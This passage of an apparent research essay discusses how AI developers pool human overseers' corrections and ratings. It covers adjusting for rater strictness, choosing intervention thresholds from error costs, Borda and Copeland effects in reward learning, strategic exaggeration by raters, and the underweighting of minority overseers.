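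*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that distinguishes systematic disagreement from careless answers by estimating a separate correct label for each subpopulation of annotators. In simulations where a minority had a quarter as much data as the majority, the method recovered most of the minority's correct labels, but it was less accurate than for the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the rate of careless answers rose from zero to 25%. The simulations also showed how an ordinary item-response model can make good annotators with a minority view look like poor ones. The method could help if the pool included several nurses and the analyst grouped them together, but one nurse among many engineers would still be hard to distinguish from someone who answers carelessly.

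Grouping people by demographics would probably not identify her. Raj tested whether six characteristics of PRISM participants, including age, education and political orientation, explained their slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after correcting for multiple tests, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variation. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that individual rating behaviour and moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do. It adds that demographics can still be a useful proxy, since collecting everyone's values is expensive. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that predictions tailored to each person were more accurate than predictions of a consensus.

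Raj also concludes that the differences between PRISM raters mostly reflect values and not rating noise, based on an estimate in which the signal was about 16 times as large as the noise. That is good evidence that the raters really differ, but a lasting habit of using the whole scale would look the same as a lasting value. The estimate also concerns the slopes, while strictness corresponds to the offsets. Raj leaves open what causes the differences.

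The premise is easier to defend if it covers only strictness that applies equally to every kind of case, since such strictness rarely comes from special knowledge. The developer could adjust for that part and investigate the rest. But even uniform strictness can express a view, as when an overseer intervenes early everywhere because she thinks a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

### Choosing the reference threshold

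A developer who only wants to compare two assistants needs a common threshold, but it doesn't have to be the right one. Moving every overseer to a threshold of 0 or 2 changes how often they would intervene, but not the gap in badness between the assistants. The argument for adjustment is therefore strongest for comparisons. The choice of threshold matters when the developer uses the corrections to block actions or to teach a system what to avoid.

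Suppose five overseers have thresholds of −3, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Three obvious choices of reference give very different policies:

| Reference | Threshold | Chance of intervening at *b* = −2 | Chance of intervening at *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 12% | 50% |
| Median | 0.5 | 8% | 38% |
| Strictest overseer | −3 | 73% | 95% |

Setting the average threshold to zero is a harmless way to fix the scale. But a developer who then blocks every action with an estimated badness above zero has adopted that average as a policy, perhaps without intending to.

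It is better to choose the threshold by comparing how serious the two kinds of error are. Suppose later outcomes show that an action of badness *b* does harm with probability logistic(*b*), so the odds of harm are e^*b*. If a miss is *R* times as serious as a false alarm, the developer should intervene whenever those odds exceed 1/*R*. The best threshold for *b* is therefore −ln(*R*).

If a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is −1.95, which is stricter than those of four of the five overseers. The mean threshold would be best only if the two errors were equally bad, and the median only if a false alarm were 1.65 times as bad as a miss. The strictest overseer's threshold would be best if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

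This calculation doesn't settle who may set *R*. Too much and too little intervention often hurt different people. A coding agent that asks for permission too often wastes its user's time, but one that deletes a customer database harms the customers.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, which lead to different answers:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. The designers' own threshold is the reference, and they may overrule any annotator who departs from it.
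- **Evidence.** Annotators help to establish a fact. If the fact is whether a dose is dangerous, the developer should prefer people who know about doses. If it is what a community finds offensive, the spread of thresholds is part of what the developer wants to measure, and adjusting it away would destroy the data.
- **Authority.** Annotators decide what the system should do, as a kind of small legislature. Moving their thresholds would mean overruling them. Coyne thinks that annotators can have this authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the company consents, so a lone annotator has none.

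Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for the annotators in each. The instructions should then fit the role. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" directs annotators to extend the company's judgement, while asking whether a system should be able to produce an output lets them decide for themselves. High agreement is a reasonable check when annotators apply a policy, but a representative group that decides for itself need not agree.

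A programmer who won't let an agent delete her files has authority simply because the files are hers. The agent should respect her threshold in her own sessions, however unusual it is. But owning the files gives her no special claim to set the threshold for other users. A developer could therefore adjust the programmer's refusals before using them to train a shared model, and leave them unadjusted in her personal settings.

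### Voting rules inside reward learning

If no threshold is clearly right, the developer has to combine conflicting views. Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use this theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

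Developers who use standard reward learning apply a voting rule even if they never chose one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats disagreement as noise around a single truth, but in effect ranks answers by the Borda rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The result holds exactly only with unlimited data and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

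For example, suppose an assistant can help fully, help cautiously or refuse. A lenient 60% of overseers prefer the answers in that order. The strict 40% prefer cautious help, then refusal, then full help:

| Answer | Average share who prefer it to an alternative | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | 60% | 2 |
| Cautious help | 70% | 1 |
| Refusal | 20% | 0 |

Reward learning would rank cautious help highest, because nobody puts it last. But many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Full help then comes first, and the views of the strict 40% do not affect the ranking.

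A weakness of the Borda rule is that near-copies of an answer can change the result. If the data contained four paraphrases of the full answer instead of one, and people were indifferent between them, each paraphrase would score 54% and cautious help only 52%. The preferred level of caution would change because of how the developer sampled the answers, even though the overseers' preferences stayed the same.

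### Exaggerated strictness

People who know how a developer combines their ratings may have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for a mean of 5. If the first person reports 0 instead of 3, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the rating she wants. The median stays at 6 either way. In this simple setting, the median gives nobody a reason to misreport if each person only wants the result to be close to her true rating.

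Ratings on several qualities leave more room for manipulation. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two qualities, which we can call helpfulness and caution. Answer X scores 0.5 on both, while answer Y scores 0.75 on helpfulness and 0 on caution. One person cares only about helpfulness and the other only about caution. Their total satisfaction is 1 with X and 0.75 with Y, so a system that maximises the total chooses X. If the first person pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes helpfulness, her reported satisfaction with X falls to zero and the total for X falls to 0.5, below Y's 0.75. The system then chooses Y, and her true satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

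Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But a method that removes every reason to misreport may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction, where *k* is the number of people. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either always follow one person or always choose between the same two options.

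Their own method leaves a small incentive to misreport. It estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each quality and chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. But the guarantee assumes the system can vary each quality independently, so it would not cover an assistant that can become more cautious only by becoming less helpful.

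The median also fails when each person wants the system to select her own report, as in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024). Everyone then moves their report toward the one they expect to be selected, and the system loses information even if one person was right all along.

Plain comparisons don't prevent exaggeration either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that standard training responds to the intensity of reported preferences. Someone who prefers one answer by one logit would choose it about 73% of the time if she answered honestly, but she can increase her influence by choosing it every time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate and richer forms of feedback as defences.

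Adjusting for severity discourages uniform exaggeration by removing its effect, but it also gives an overseer a reason to ignore problems she notices. The nurse could lower her overall flag rate from 15% to 10% by ignoring more than half of the problems she notices in answers that don't mention doses, so that she flags only 4.4% of those answers. The model would then estimate her severity as average and leave her dose flags at full strength.

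Payments can also encourage honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions two such methods, Bayesian truth serum and output agreement. But a scheme that paid people only for matching each other would encourage the nurse to stay silent about doses.

These results show what overseers could gain by exaggerating, but they don't measure how often overseers do it. Paid annotators who never learn how a company uses their ratings have little reason to exaggerate. The risk is greater when overseers know the pooling rule and care about the outcome, as employees or campaigners might.

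### Overseers in the minority

Majority voting gives a minority less influence than its share of the pool. Suppose 20% of overseers would flag a certain kind of joke. A randomly chosen panel of three that decides by majority flags it 10% of the time, and a panel of nine flags it 2% of the time. Recording the share of overseers who objected preserves the disagreement, but someone still has to decide what share is enough to act on.

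If a strict minority of overseers delays a company's releases, the company has a motive to call their strictness a rater effect and correct for it. Conitzer and colleagues warn that developers could abuse corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. They also ask whether the "true" values that a correction tries to recover correspond to anything real.

Careful selection can have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues state that their measures are not meant for excluding groups whose scores follow the reference less closely. But they suggest that developers who work from guidelines should choose the most responsive raters within every group. That would keep every group in the pool but remove the members who disagree most with the guidelines, so the pool would represent the population's demographics better than its views.

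Sometimes the developer can avoid combining views. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train several reward models, offer several answers or adapt to each user. Personal thresholds suit a coding agent, which can ask one programmer before every deletion and rarely ask another. They work less well when one person's leniency puts others at risk. For example, a robot in a shared kitchen needs one rule about knives for everyone who works there.

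When a single rule is necessary, the developer can keep the original corrections alongside the adjusted ones and list the overseers whose verdicts changed most. Raj recommends an audit of minority raters when rare views matter, and this list would be a practical place to start. The developer could ask each overseer on it to explain a few interventions. Keeping the originals also lets the developer reverse an adjustment if later outcomes show that a strict overseer was right.
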